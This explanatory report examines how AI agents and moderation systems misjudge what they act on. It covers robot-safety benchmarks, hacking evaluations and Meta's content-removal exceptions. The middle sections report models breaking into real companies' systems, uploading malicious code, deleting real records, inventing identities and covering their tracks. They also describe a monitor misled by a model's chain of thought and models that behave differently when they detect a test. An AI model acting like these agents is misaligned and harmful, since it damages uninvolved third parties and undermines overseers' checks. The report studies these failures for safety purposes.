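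Even an agent that is fairly sure it sees a doll has good reason to stop before putting a hot pan on it. If it is 99% sure, refusing would be unnecessary 99 times in 100, but going ahead the other time would burn a child. The agent can easily ask the owner, so checking its guess before acting matters more than labeling the simulated object correctly. Some software agents have made the same kind of guess about live computer systems.

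The experiment with the real doll shows that doubt about what an object is can make a model more cautious. Models refused to stab the doll in 70 of 118 trials, and 69 of these refusals came before the arm moved. In 35 of the 69, models refused because the doll might be a real infant, and in another 22 because of what it represented. Such doubt would look like an error in an object-recognition test. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly identified the doll in three attempts and stabbed it anyway. Sun and colleagues regard this as a failure of alignment, mainly because the model had refused every time when they made the request in text. Stabbing a doll harms nobody, so it is weak evidence about what the model would do to a baby it recognised.

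### VLAs and what their safety training covered

The eight VLAs tested on LBJ-Bench showed almost no sign of declining to act in hazardous episodes. Chang and colleagues counted a VLA as inactive if its gripper touched nothing and stayed within 3 cm of where it started. Only the original OpenVLA was ever inactive, in 4.4% of hazardous episodes, and it couldn't complete any of the safe scenes either.

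| VLA | Harm in hazardous scenes | Safe scenes completed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, fine-tuned for these tasks | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 2.9% | 8.3% |
| π0 | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| π0, fine-tuned for these tasks | 13.8% | 33.3% |
| π0.5 | 19.0% | 19.4% |
| π0.5, fine-tuned for these tasks | 34.6% | 38.9% |
| π0.5, safety-trained | 20.9% | 25.0% |

Fine-tuning on 540 demonstrations with similar objects and no hazards made all three models more capable and more harmful. A low harm rate therefore shows little about a VLA's safety unless the model can also do the tasks. *HazardArena* (2026) addresses this by pairing each dangerous task with a safe one that needs the same movements, such as moving a power bank to a tray instead of a stovetop. If a model can complete the safe version, lack of skill is unlikely to explain what it does in the dangerous one.

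The safety-trained π0.5 did no better than the original overall, and it never stayed still. In the collision scenes it did much worse, causing harm in 47.4% of episodes, compared with 20.5% for the original. These results don't necessarily mean that safety training failed, because the training didn't cover refusal. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Safety*, trained the model on 19,664 demonstrations of collision-free movement and held out their material on refusing dangerous instructions to use as an uncontaminated test.

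The model had therefore practised steering around obstacles on the way to a goal. In an LBJ-Bench collision scene, reaching the goal causes the harm, so even a careful route can't avoid it. The result shows that training a model to avoid collisions doesn't teach it to decline tasks. Cui and colleagues did not try training a VLA to decline, so the result isn't evidence against doing that.

### Other experiments with the danger in the scene

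*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six VLM agents on eleven tasks in which the instruction is harmless in itself, but something in the scene makes it dangerous to follow. Each task came in six forms, ranging from a chat question about an imaginary robot to control of a simulated arm. If a model declined, a scripted operator pushed back up to three times without adding information about the hazard.

The rate of unsafe actions rose from 14% in chat to 47% with the simulated arm. The whole increase came from the three models with downloadable weights, whose rates rose from 2%, 12% and 42% to between 80% and 90%. The closed models showed no clear increase. GPT-6 Astra did nothing unsafe in 100 episodes with the simulated arm, although it caused harm in 39.2% of episodes on LBJ-Bench. Much of that harm came from the poisoning scenes, but the contrast also shows that a single score describes a model poorly.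 GPT-6 Astra's caution with the arm also led it to leave 25% of the harmless tasks unfinished.

Alt found that the models had flagged the hazard in 73% of unsafe episodes before acting, whereas LBJ-Bench found that agents often don't mention it. Much of the difference comes from episodes in which a model declined and then acted after pushback, since a model that has declined has usually named the danger. When the models controlled a robot, 217 of the 547 unsafe episodes happened after pushback, and 177 of the 547 included no mention of the hazard. If all 177 were among the 330 without pushback, the share of those with no mention would be 54%, close to the 48.7% on LBJ-Bench. A single reassurance was often enough to get a model to act after it had declined. Claude Fable 5.2 acted on the original instruction in only 2 of 220 episodes, but acted after pushback in 54 more.

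One of Alt's tasks is unusually close to a case of hidden identity. An operator asks the robot to pick up a mug, but the mug is a picture on a monitor, and trying to grasp it damages the screen. When a text log described the mug as "on the screen", most models interpreted this as a mug standing on the monitor, and 50 of 60 episodes ended badly. With camera images, the number fell to 30, and the closed models recognised the picture. The outcome depended on the quality of the evidence, as it did with the outdated record at Minab.

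Coding agents that control a robot by writing programs have done no better. In *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, Sun and Zhang (2026) tested three GPT models on normally harmless requests that the scene made dangerous, such as switching on a cooker with an empty pot on it. None of them refused or asked for confirmation. GPT-6 Astra reached the unsafe outcome in 71% of these tasks at low reasoning effort and 94% at high effort, so extra reasoning seems to have made it better at finishing the task rather than noticing the danger.

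### Looking before acting

An agent could reduce uncertainty by inspecting an object before acting on it, but the agents in these experiments rarely changed their decisions after a closer look. On LBJ-Bench, 88% of safe refusals came at the first call, before the arm moved. With the real robot, only 12 of 214 safety refusals came partway through the task, usually after the wrist camera had shown the object up close. In 11 of those 12 cases, the evidence was already clear in the first picture. Sun and colleagues conclude that models check for harm once at the start and seldom again.

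Robots can learn to look more carefully when the task rewards it. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), agents moved their cameras to take the measurements they needed and measured again before acting. Before inserting a peg with 0.1 mm of clearance, one agent touched the board beside the hole to check its height. *ActiveArena* (2026) tests whether robots search for evidence that is out of view, such as a particular novel inside a backpack. These experiments concern precision and search, not safety, but a robot would need the same skills to find a kitten in a laundry basket before emptying the basket into a washing machine.

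In Alt's laboratory tasks, the robot can also check records to see what a container holds before moving it. An operator asked DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to put anything that needed to stay cold in a fridge meant only for reagents. The model checked the records, found that the bottle contained a *Salmonella* culture, and declined. When the operator replied that the fridge would be fine, the model put the bottle in. It gave way like this in nine of its ten episodes.

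## Software agents that took real systems for simulated ones

In several hacking exercises in 2026, AI agents mistook real companies' computer systems for part of the exercise and broke into them. Some of the robot agents in LBJ-Bench called a simulated baby a doll, which was less dangerous and arguably true.

### How the exercises reached real companies

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tests how well each new model can hack before releasing it. In a common test, the *capture-the-flag* exercise, the model receives a fictional scenario and must break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the "flag". Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises whose prompts stated that everything was simulated and that the models had no internet access. The models did have access, because of a misunderstanding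 between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the exercises.

The prompts also didn't limit where a model could look for the flag, so the model had to work out which systems were part of the exercise. The target machine was a task object, and the systems of uninvolved companies were protected entities.

Anthropic discovered the problem in July 2026. OpenAI had just disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar cases. It found three incidents, each with a different model, and in August it found a fourth from January. All the models ran without the filters that block hacking in the released versions.

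### Three responses to signs of reality

Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models, attacked the same real company in four runs. After failing to find the flag on the intended machine, it found a company with almost the same name as the fictional one. In its *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes out between actions, it described the company's website and users as real. It assumed that they belonged to the exercise anyway, because the names matched and it could reach the site from the exercise network. It then copied user data and altered records.

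Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Early in the run, it had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet must be simulated, partly because it didn't recognise the genuine organisations that vouched for the websites' identities and partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. When automatic scanners began installing the package, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

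The third was an internal research model, roughly as capable as Mythos 5. Its target had shut down automatically. While looking for it, the model spent a long time testing whether the internet it had found was real. It concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet and that the machines near its target were there for other competitors. It broke into one of those machines. Much later it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

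In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried to give up, but the command for ending the task didn't work. It tried to end the task seven more times during the run, and also broke into a third party's machine. It never called the environment simulated but, like Opus 4.7, it assumed that whatever it had found belonged to the exercise.

The models were working on different exercises and saw different evidence, so these runs can't show which of them is generally more careful.

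### Replaying the Mythos 5 run

For Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), researchers replayed the runs to find out why the models had carried on. They cut a transcript at a chosen point, changed something the model could see, and had it continue from there many times. Another model then classified the behavior in these continuations.

In one test, researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs that its tools had returned during the run, one at a time and without context. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly identified only three outputs, or about 1%, as signs of a real system. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and did not address the question for the other 27%.

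This comparison probably overstates the bias. The researchers asked the copies a direct question that the original model often didn't ask itself. The copies also lacked the prompt's statement that there was no internet access, which the original model had good reason to trust. Because designers try to make such exercises realistic, realistic output may be only weak evidence that a system is real, with a likelihood ratio slightly above 1. A careful reasoner could therefore have started out believing the systems were simulated, but it should have come to doubt this more as evidence accumulated, whereas Mythos 5 mostly came to doubt it less.

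The researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to uploading the package, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. The figure soon fell to about 15%, and it was near zero when the model published the package. It rose again to about 40% after the software replaced older parts of the transcript with a summary, so the model's earlier reasoning may have been sustaining its belief that the systems were simulated. However, an earlier summary had no such effect.

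Its answers also varied with things unrelated to the truth. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when the researchers described the question as a private note that no operator would read, and in 13% otherwise. When it acknowledged possible harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it took the acknowledgment back in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered this to 1 or 2% when challenged, although it had received no new evidence.

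Next, the researchers strengthened the evidence that the target was real by adding technical details typical of live systems. When the model was about to commit to its plan, this raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. The added details made no clear difference to whether the model went ahead, which it did in about 45% of replays with or without them.

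Adding one unambiguous statement that the machine was live on the public internet and not a replica worked much better. The model then abandoned its original plan in every replay, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to upload the package instead.

One rough test, described earlier in this report, is whether a system would stop if given the correct label. Mythos 5 mostly passes, so its fault lay at least partly in how it represented its situation. But it stopped only when it had almost no room to doubt that the internet was real, which is a poor rule when a mistake would harm strangers.

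The model also responded to a reminder that it should interact only with the systems named in its task. How well the reminder worked depended on how recently it had appeared.

| Model turns between the reminder and the next action | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model's own continued activity overrides the instruction, and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it examined closely. Part of the effect may come from the method. If the turns after the reminder came from the original run, the model was reading a record in which it had apparently already ignored the reminder, and it may have kept ignoring it for that reason. The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, though, so if a reminder loses half its effect within a few turns, a single instruction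 at the start may do little by the end.

The model's written reasoning could mislead other systems too. Anthropic tested an automated monitor that reviews transcripts for sabotage and extreme recklessness. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the chain of thought described the environment as simulated and the monitor treated that description as true. When the researchers removed the chain of thought, leaving only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half. A second system is therefore not an independent check if it reads the first one's account of its environment.

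### Replaying the run that stopped

The internal model's decision to stop was the most encouraging part of the July disclosure, but it was unusual. When the researchers replayed the run from the point where the model had recognised the company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. It never did so when they replaced the company's real name with a fictitious one. It always backed off when they wrote the opening of its reasoning and stated there that the target was real.

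Even with a low chance of stopping in any ten actions, the model might eventually have stopped. If each stretch of ten were independent, it would have about a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions (1 − 0.945¹⁰). But the decisions may not be independent, since a model that has explained away a company's name once may do so every time. Anthropic is unsure which is closer to the truth.

The model's long investigation of the internet was also one-sided. It read 31% of the evidence from that period as real, whereas a separate copy that saw each piece alone read 66% as real. In replays of the investigation, 75% of the time the model concluded that it was in a simulation. When the researchers told the model that it had explained away the signs of reality, it acknowledged some bias every time.

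The model's judgment of whether systems were real seems to have depended on how badly it needed a target. When the researchers showed it only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, it never attacked the real systems, but it always looked for other targets that might be simulated. When they told it that it could end a broken task without penalty, it gave up in every replay within four turns of finding that its target was down. If it was already debating whether the internet was real when they told it this, it gave up within ten turns in only 40% of replays. A way to quit might have prevented this incident, and possibly the January one, in which the model tried to quit and couldn't.

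### A false belief or biased reasoning?

Anthropic has given two accounts of why this happened. In July, it described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that connects a model to its tools). In this account, the models had a false belief because their instructions were false, and they kept to the task they had been given. The company thought they probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet at all if the prompt had explained what was in scope. It was also somewhat reassured that the newest model had stopped.

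Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* reports that OpenAI's models, mistakenly connected to the internet in a test with Irregular, also broke into a real website that had the same name as a fictional company. Since models from two developers made the same error, the test set-up is probably part of the explanation.

By the end of August, Anthropic had moved towards a different explanation. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task, but still held that the set-up had contributed. The September assessment went further and attributed the behaviour to *biased reasoning* (interpreting evidence in ways that justified what the models were doing) and *recklessness*. Anthropic also wrote that it should not have made such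 strong claims in July about what the models believed, based only on what the models said.

The replays are good evidence for some of this. A simple false belief would not explain why Mythos 5 acted the same way when it said the internet might well be real, or why its estimate of the danger fell when somebody questioned it. Recklessness is easier to establish than bias because it doesn't depend on what the model believed. Someone who fires into a building they sincerely believe is probably empty is still reckless.

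It is much less clear whether Mythos 5 internally represented the environment as real while calling it simulated. The researchers used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words, and these picked up a signal that the environment was real in 44 of the 234 actions where the model called it simulated. But the tools can produce plausible descriptions of things that aren't in that activity, and Anthropic considers the results inconclusive.

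The replays also have limits. They begin partway through a run, so the model may be continuing misconduct already in the transcript. Edited transcripts don't perfectly match the original conditions, and the researchers couldn't check every classification by hand. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that a bad action isn't enough to show misalignment, and that closer investigation of worrying behaviour has mostly found benign explanations. Here the company's closer investigation found a less benign one that was also less flattering to its own products, which counts slightly in its favour.

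Anthropic did not find a single cause in Mythos 5's training. In about 0.025% of episodes of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that it was in a simulation, which it was. Most training environments are simulated, so a model may learn to assume a simulation whenever it is unsure, and then make the same assumption about real systems.

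A training decision may also have contributed. The company had built some practice tasks that could not be completed properly and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It left these tasks out of the final version of Mythos 5, partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy, and now considers the omission a mistake. A version trained with a broader set of such tasks averaged about 2.8 on a scale of biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

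METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate the incidents, with access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. It doesn't appear to have published its findings yet. In October, METR staff published a related review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They worked solely from the company's internal risk report, so their review can't settle which account of the incidents is right.

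### How newer models behaved

To test other models, Anthropic built simulated exercises that could be solved only by going outside the stated scope. It counted a run as severely harmful if the model did something such as planting malicious software, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. A second set consisted of ordinary software engineering, data engineering and system maintenance tasks that the model could complete only by probing or breaking out of its *sandbox*, the closed environment it is supposed to work in.

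| Model | Hacking exercise: runs with a severely harmful action | Ordinary coding tasks: runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |

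Anthropic emphasises the large improvement from Mythos 5 to Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, but in the hacking exercise both newer models did slightly worse than Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company. Mythos 5 looks more like an outlier than the start of a steady trend. Progress is clearer in the coding tasks, where agents also crossed boundaries, so the problem isn't limited to hacking exercises.

In replays of the original incidents, Opus 5's behaviour varied. It held back every time in the Mythos 5 transcript, when replayed from just before that model committed to the upload, but almost never when replayed from the point where the internal model had begun to attack its target's neighbours. Mythos 5.1 held back in roughly 75% to 85% of replays of all three incidents. Each replay lasted a single turn and began in the middle of another model's work, so the results are weak evidence of what either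 model would do from the start.

A deeper problem with the simulated exercises is that models can recognize them. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after they had correctly said that the environment was simulated. A model that misbehaves only when it recognizes a simulation would get a bad score but might be safe in reality. A model could also behave well only because it suspects a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disagree about whether newer models do better because of improved training or because they can tell they are being evaluated.

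### An incident where the agent's belief is unclear

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident in late July. It ran hacking challenges 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs.

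In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It invented identities to pressure the maintainer to approve the code, and when somebody publicly objected, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access to download tools, so a false statement that there was no internet can't explain what they did. Some prompts may still have misled them by wrongly implying that no solution existed within the intended scope, although agents also overstepped in runs where they had what they needed. The agent also seems to have chosen its victim by mistake. A diagram from AISI's technical report, reproduced by the software developer Willison (2026), describes a keyword search that turned up a project the agent "appeared to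 mistakenly believe was connected to the task".

AISI says it found mixed evidence and can't be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. The agent's fake identities and cover-up suggest that it expected somebody to read its messages and object, but it might have behaved the same way towards a maintainer it took for a character in the exercise.

Outside experts disagreed about how worrying the case was. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute objected to calling the systems rogue, since "you ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks". Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, was more worried, because similar behaviour has appeared in models from several developers that have strong financial reasons to prevent it. Both could be right, because asking a model to hack explains why it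 attacked something but not why it kept choosing targets that nobody had authorised.

### What a system is, and whether an agent may attack it

Mythos 5 misidentified its target as simulated, or at least described it that way. Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company but wrongly treated the attack as authorised. An agent can be right about what its target is and wrong about whether it has permission to act, or the reverse, as these invented examples show.

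| | The agent has permission | The agent does not have permission |
|---|---|---|
| **The system is real** | A bank's server that the bank has hired testers to attack | A shop's server whose name resembles the target's |
| **The system is simulated** | The exercise's target machine | The machine that keeps the scores for the exercise |

When Anthropic replayed the Opus 4.7 transcript and asked the model whether the company was real, 89% of its answers were yes. It also answered that it was authorised to access the system 75% of the time. The researchers then added different kinds of evidence at the point where the model was about to attack.

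| Evidence added | Only read from the real site | Tried to change, scan or break into it | Left it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 21% | 31% |
| A record showing that the business had existed for years | 50% | 17% | 33% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 21% | 2% | 77% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Further proof that the company was real made no difference, because the model already knew it was. Evidence about permission changed its behaviour a great deal, but the model rarely looked for such evidence on its own. It questioned who owned the site or whether it was authorised in only 1.5% of replays. When the researchers asked who exactly had granted permission, and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it had none.

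An agent usually learns what a system is by examining it, but it can't learn that way whether it has permission, because permission depends on what somebody has agreed to. A site may carry a notice that forbids access, but the lack of a notice doesn't grant permission, and being able to reach the site proves very little. In this case, Opus 4.7 also found accounts on the site with names that referred to a capture-the-flag exercise. Anthropic suspects that other AI agents had left them there, so the traces of earlier mistakes could have looked like confirmation that the site was part of the exercise.

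The question of permission also has a sensible default. An agent that can't identify any permission to attack a company should assume it has none, but there is no similar default for whether the internet is real. In principle, Mythos 5 could have stopped without resolving its doubts, because its task never mentioned PyPI's other users. But its permission was vague and may have depended on whether the system was real. Anthropic thinks uploading the package was plausibly an intended solution, in which case it would have been allowed in a simulated repository and forbidden in the real one. An agent with a conditional permission like this has to work out both what it is permitted to do and whether the system is real.

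An agent that misjudges what it is permitted to do can destroy live data even when it knows the data is real. In the most aggressive of its four runs, Opus 4.7 deleted a user's account from the real company's system. It had already described the people in the database as real users, so a better detector of real systems would not have saved the account. The model listed the deletion among the things it should not have done only after the researchers asked about its authorisation, and it added that it had probably removed a genuine record. An agent that maintains a company's software often has legitimate access to live data and could make the same mistake without breaking into anything.

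After the incidents, Anthropic asked outside testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of descriptions, such as "You do not have internet access". An instruction still applies if the agent finds that it does have access. If the agent was given a description, that description is now false, as it was in these incidents, so it no longer guides the agent and may even lead it to conclude that the internet it has found must be fake.

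## Exceptions to removal rules in content moderation

Content moderation raises the same question of permission on a much larger scale. A platform lets its software and staff remove a class of posts, such as nude pictures, but exempts some posts that fit the description, such as pictures that teach women to recognise breast cancer. The posts the rule is meant for are the task objects, and the exempt posts are the protected entities.

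It is usually clear what a picture shows. But an exempt picture may contain the same nudity as a forbidden one and differ only in why someone posted it, so even a perfect nudity detector would remove both.

Moderators use classifiers that detect violations, so they call a wrongly removed post a false positive. In this report, however, the exempt post is the protected entity, so removing it is a miss and leaving a forbidden post up is a false alarm.

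Facebook and Instagram provide unusually well-documented cases because their owner, Meta, set up the Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews individual decisions. The Board can order Meta to reverse a decision, but its recommendations about rules and software are not binding. It chooses which appeals to hear, so its cases show how exceptions fail but can't be used to estimate how often they fail.

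### The breast-cancer post

In October 2020, an Instagram user in Brazil posted a pink image with a Portuguese title about the signs of breast cancer. It contained eight photographs with labels such as "ripples" and "wounds", and five showed uncovered female nipples. Facebook (now Meta) generally banned such pictures on both Facebook and Instagram, but its rule made an exception for health-related situations and named breast-cancer awareness as an example.

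According to the Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, a classifier trained to find nudity in photographs removed a post without human involvement. The classifier was right about the nudity, but Facebook's automated systems failed to recognise the words "breast cancer", written in Portuguese at the top left of the image. The system had all the evidence it needed to apply the exception for breast cancer awareness but didn't interpret it correctly.

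The user appealed to Facebook without success, and possibly no person ever looked at the post. Facebook had also quoted Instagram's guidelines to the user, which mentioned mastectomy scars and breastfeeding but not cancer awareness. A careful reader could have concluded that the removal was correct.

Facebook restored the post in early December, after the Oversight Board had selected the case, and admitted the mistake. It then argued there was nothing left for the Board to decide. The Board disagreed, partly because the post belonged to an October awareness campaign and was down for the whole campaign. The Board recommended better detection of text in images, human review of appeals against automated nudity removals, and regular audits of a representative sample of automated removals.

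### Whether the error recurred

In July 2021, Meta introduced software that was better at finding references to breast cancer in the text of Instagram posts. Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* reports that, over 30 days in early 2023, the software sent human reviewers 2,500 posts that the older system would have removed. Meta told the Board the figure was 1,000 for a slightly later period. Reviewers may have removed some of these posts anyway, and neither figure measures how many exempt posts the software still removed.

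The Oversight Board's *Breast Cancer Awareness Content* (2025) covers 15 posts by users in 11 countries, all from October and November 2024. Six contained illustrations of symptoms, five showed mastectomy scars and nipple tattoos, and four had photographs with captions about people's experience of the disease. Meta had removed all 15, and its *Breast Cancer Awareness Content Bundle* (2025) acknowledges that every removal was an error.

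The Oversight Board did not report whether software or people made these decisions, so we can't tell from the cases whether the new text detection failed. The cases do show that the appeals process failed 15 times. Meta had declined to guarantee human review of such appeals, saying that people already reviewed most of them except when capacity was short. The Board also considers that Meta never addressed its recommendation to audit samples.

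Meta has since begun to publish its *enforcement precision*, the share of its removals that were correct. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was a mistake. By the end of the first half of 2026, the averages were about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to the *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

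Precision, like overall accuracy, can be high even when recall for protected posts is zero. A hypothetical platform that removes 100,000 nude pictures, including all 500 that its cancer exception covers, has a precision of 99.5%.

The company is now moving its moderation to large language models and expects to need less human review in areas the models handle well. It credits them with reducing the prevalence of nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. A current model should easily be able to read a Portuguese title, which would remove one cause of the 2020 error. But the drop in nudity isn't evidence that the models wrongly remove fewer exempt posts, because a system that removed those posts too would produce the same drop.

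### Footage of war

Platforms also ban most footage of mutilated bodies, but exempt some of it because the public needs to know about atrocities. Such footage can be evidence in a war-crimes trial. For the BBC's *AI* (2023), reporters tested the exemption with four videos by Ihor Zakharenko, a former travel journalist who had filmed the bodies of at least 17 civilians shot near Kyiv. When they uploaded the videos from dummy accounts, Instagram removed three within a minute. YouTube restricted the same three to adults, then removed them ten minutes later, and an appeal arguing that they contained evidence of war crimes failed.

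The dummy accounts presumably gave the software little information about who was posting and why, so the test may have been harder for it than a journalist's own upload would be. But witnesses to a massacre often have new or obscure accounts too.

The BBC also interviewed Imad, who owned a pharmacy in Aleppo when a barrel bomb fell nearby in 2013. Years later, when he applied for asylum in the EU, officials asked for proof that he had been there. He was sure that television crews had filmed his pharmacy, but his search led to a deleted video.

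Similar removals still happen. In February 2026, two Instagram users posted videos from Iran, where the authorities had violently suppressed protests. One video showed a hospital in Tehran. The other showed the morgues of Mashhad, and the user who posted it hoped to help people find their relatives' bodies. Both had Farsi captions that warned viewers and explained the footage. According to the Oversight Board's *Graphic Videos From Iran*, Meta removed both videos and restored them, with a warning screen and an age limit, only after the Board raised the appeals.

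Part of the problem was how Meta wrote the exception. In an April 2026 decision on another group of graphic posts, the Oversight Board recalled a finding from an earlier case in Sudan. The introduction to Meta's policy on graphic content allowed posts that raise awareness, but the specific rules below it contained no such exception. One of the April posts, described in Meta's *Graphic Content in Awareness-Raising Context* (2026), showed people burned in a gas-truck explosion in Mexico City and explained why a bystander shouldn't pour a bucket of water on them. Meta had told its reviewers to follow the letter of the specific rules, so a reviewer who applied them correctly could still remove a post that the policy was meant to protect.

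### Lower thresholds after 7 October 2023

After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, violent and hateful posts surged. Meta lowered the thresholds at which several of its classifiers removed content from Israel and Gaza. The Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* explains that this made Meta less likely to miss forbidden posts but more likely to remove permitted ones by mistake. Meta accepted this trade-off for the sake of safety. It had not restored the old thresholds by 11 December.

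Meta cut the threshold for Instagram comments in the region from 80% to 40%, according to Wall Street Journal figures relayed in Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*. When violent comments kept coming from the Palestinian territories, Meta lowered it to 25% there.

If the scores were accurate probabilities, one in five comments that just reached the 80% threshold would be permissible. At a threshold of 40%, this would rise to three in five, and at 25%, to three in four. The average error rate would be lower because many comments score well above the threshold. But the scores may have been poor where Meta relied on them most. *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (2023), a summary of the story by one of the Journal reporters, notes that Meta's software had performed poorly on the Palestinian dialect of Arabic.

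A Meta spokesperson told the Journal that more Palestinian comments broke the rules, so the company needed a lower threshold there to get the same result as elsewhere. The aim is coherent, but the lower threshold equalises how much abuse gets through by making wrongful removals more common for one group. Muslim employees objected internally that this contradicted Meta's public promise to apply its rules equally.

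In the Al-Shifa case, an Instagram user posted a video in the second week of November of the aftermath of a strike on or near the hospital in Gaza City. It showed dead and injured people, including children, and the caption condemned the attack. Meta's software removed it. The user appealed, and software rejected the appeal because a classifier was highly confident that the video broke the rules. After the Board took the case, Meta could not tell whether the video showed internal organs, which its rule prohibited, but concluded that the post should have stayed up behind a warning screen either way because of the video's purpose.

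The Oversight Board suspected that the lower threshold had contributed to the removal. That is possible, but the video scored highly enough for Meta to reject an appeal automatically, so it might have been above the old threshold as well. The appeal was a clearer failure because it relied on a classifier's score, as the removal had, and so was hardly an independent check. Anthropic's monitor had a similar weakness when it relied on a model's own description of its environment.

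### How an image bank multiplies one mistake

A classifier evaluates each post separately, so its mistakes are at least partly independent. Meta also keeps *matching banks*, which it uses to apply a single decision to every copy of an image. Once reviewers decide that an image breaks a rule, software converts it into a *hash*, a string of data that identifies it, and looks for matches among new uploads or everything already posted. Depending on the bank, Meta may delete the matching posts, cover them with a warning screen or leave them alone. CDT (2022), a digital-rights organisation, notes that Meta also shares a hash database with other companies to find terrorist content. A mistaken entry there could affect several platforms.

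In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon of the national police crest with three officers beating a person on the ground. Meta removed it 16 months later. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) traces the removal to a reviewer who had mistakenly put the image in a bank meant for criminal organisations. Two reviewers were supposed to agree before anything went into this type of bank.

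The bank then removed other people's copies as well. Of the 215 users who appealed, 210 won, so the reviewers were right about 98% of the time. The successful appeals triggered an alert to Meta's engineers, but a month later the image was still in the bank, where it could keep matching new copies. At least 215 copies were removed, but Meta did not allow the Oversight Board to publish the total.

Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* describes a sensible fix that the company calls an "appeals circuit breaker". After a few successful appeals, the software stops acting on the image until somebody reviews it again. Some teams already had this feature in 2023, and Meta expected more to adopt it. The company refused to publish error rates for its banks, arguing that they would mislead because later stages of moderation can correct a bank's mistakes. In the Colombian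 case, though, the later stages had corrected individual posts but not the source of the error.

Even a bank without mistaken entries cannot easily apply exceptions that depend on purpose, because it compares images and not the captions around them. After the October attack, Meta added a video of a woman begging her kidnappers not to kill her to a bank. Meta's rule at the time banned such footage even when people shared it to condemn the attack. Hostages' families then began sharing similar videos to raise awareness. The Oversight Board's *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel* reports that Meta made an exception around 20 October, but only for accounts on a list that guaranteed them extra human review. Meta was not confident it had enough reviewers for everyone else, so it did not extend the exception to them until 16 November.

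Banks can also extend a correction to identical posts. After restoring the Al-Shifa video, Meta banked a copy so that identical videos would stay up behind a warning screen. This prevents the same wrongful removal for other users, but it would presumably also protect a copy posted to celebrate the deaths.

### When people miss the exception too

The Oversight Board has often blamed wrongful removals on too little human oversight. Its *Posts Condemning Bus Harassment* (2026) complicates this explanation because people made the decisions in both cases.

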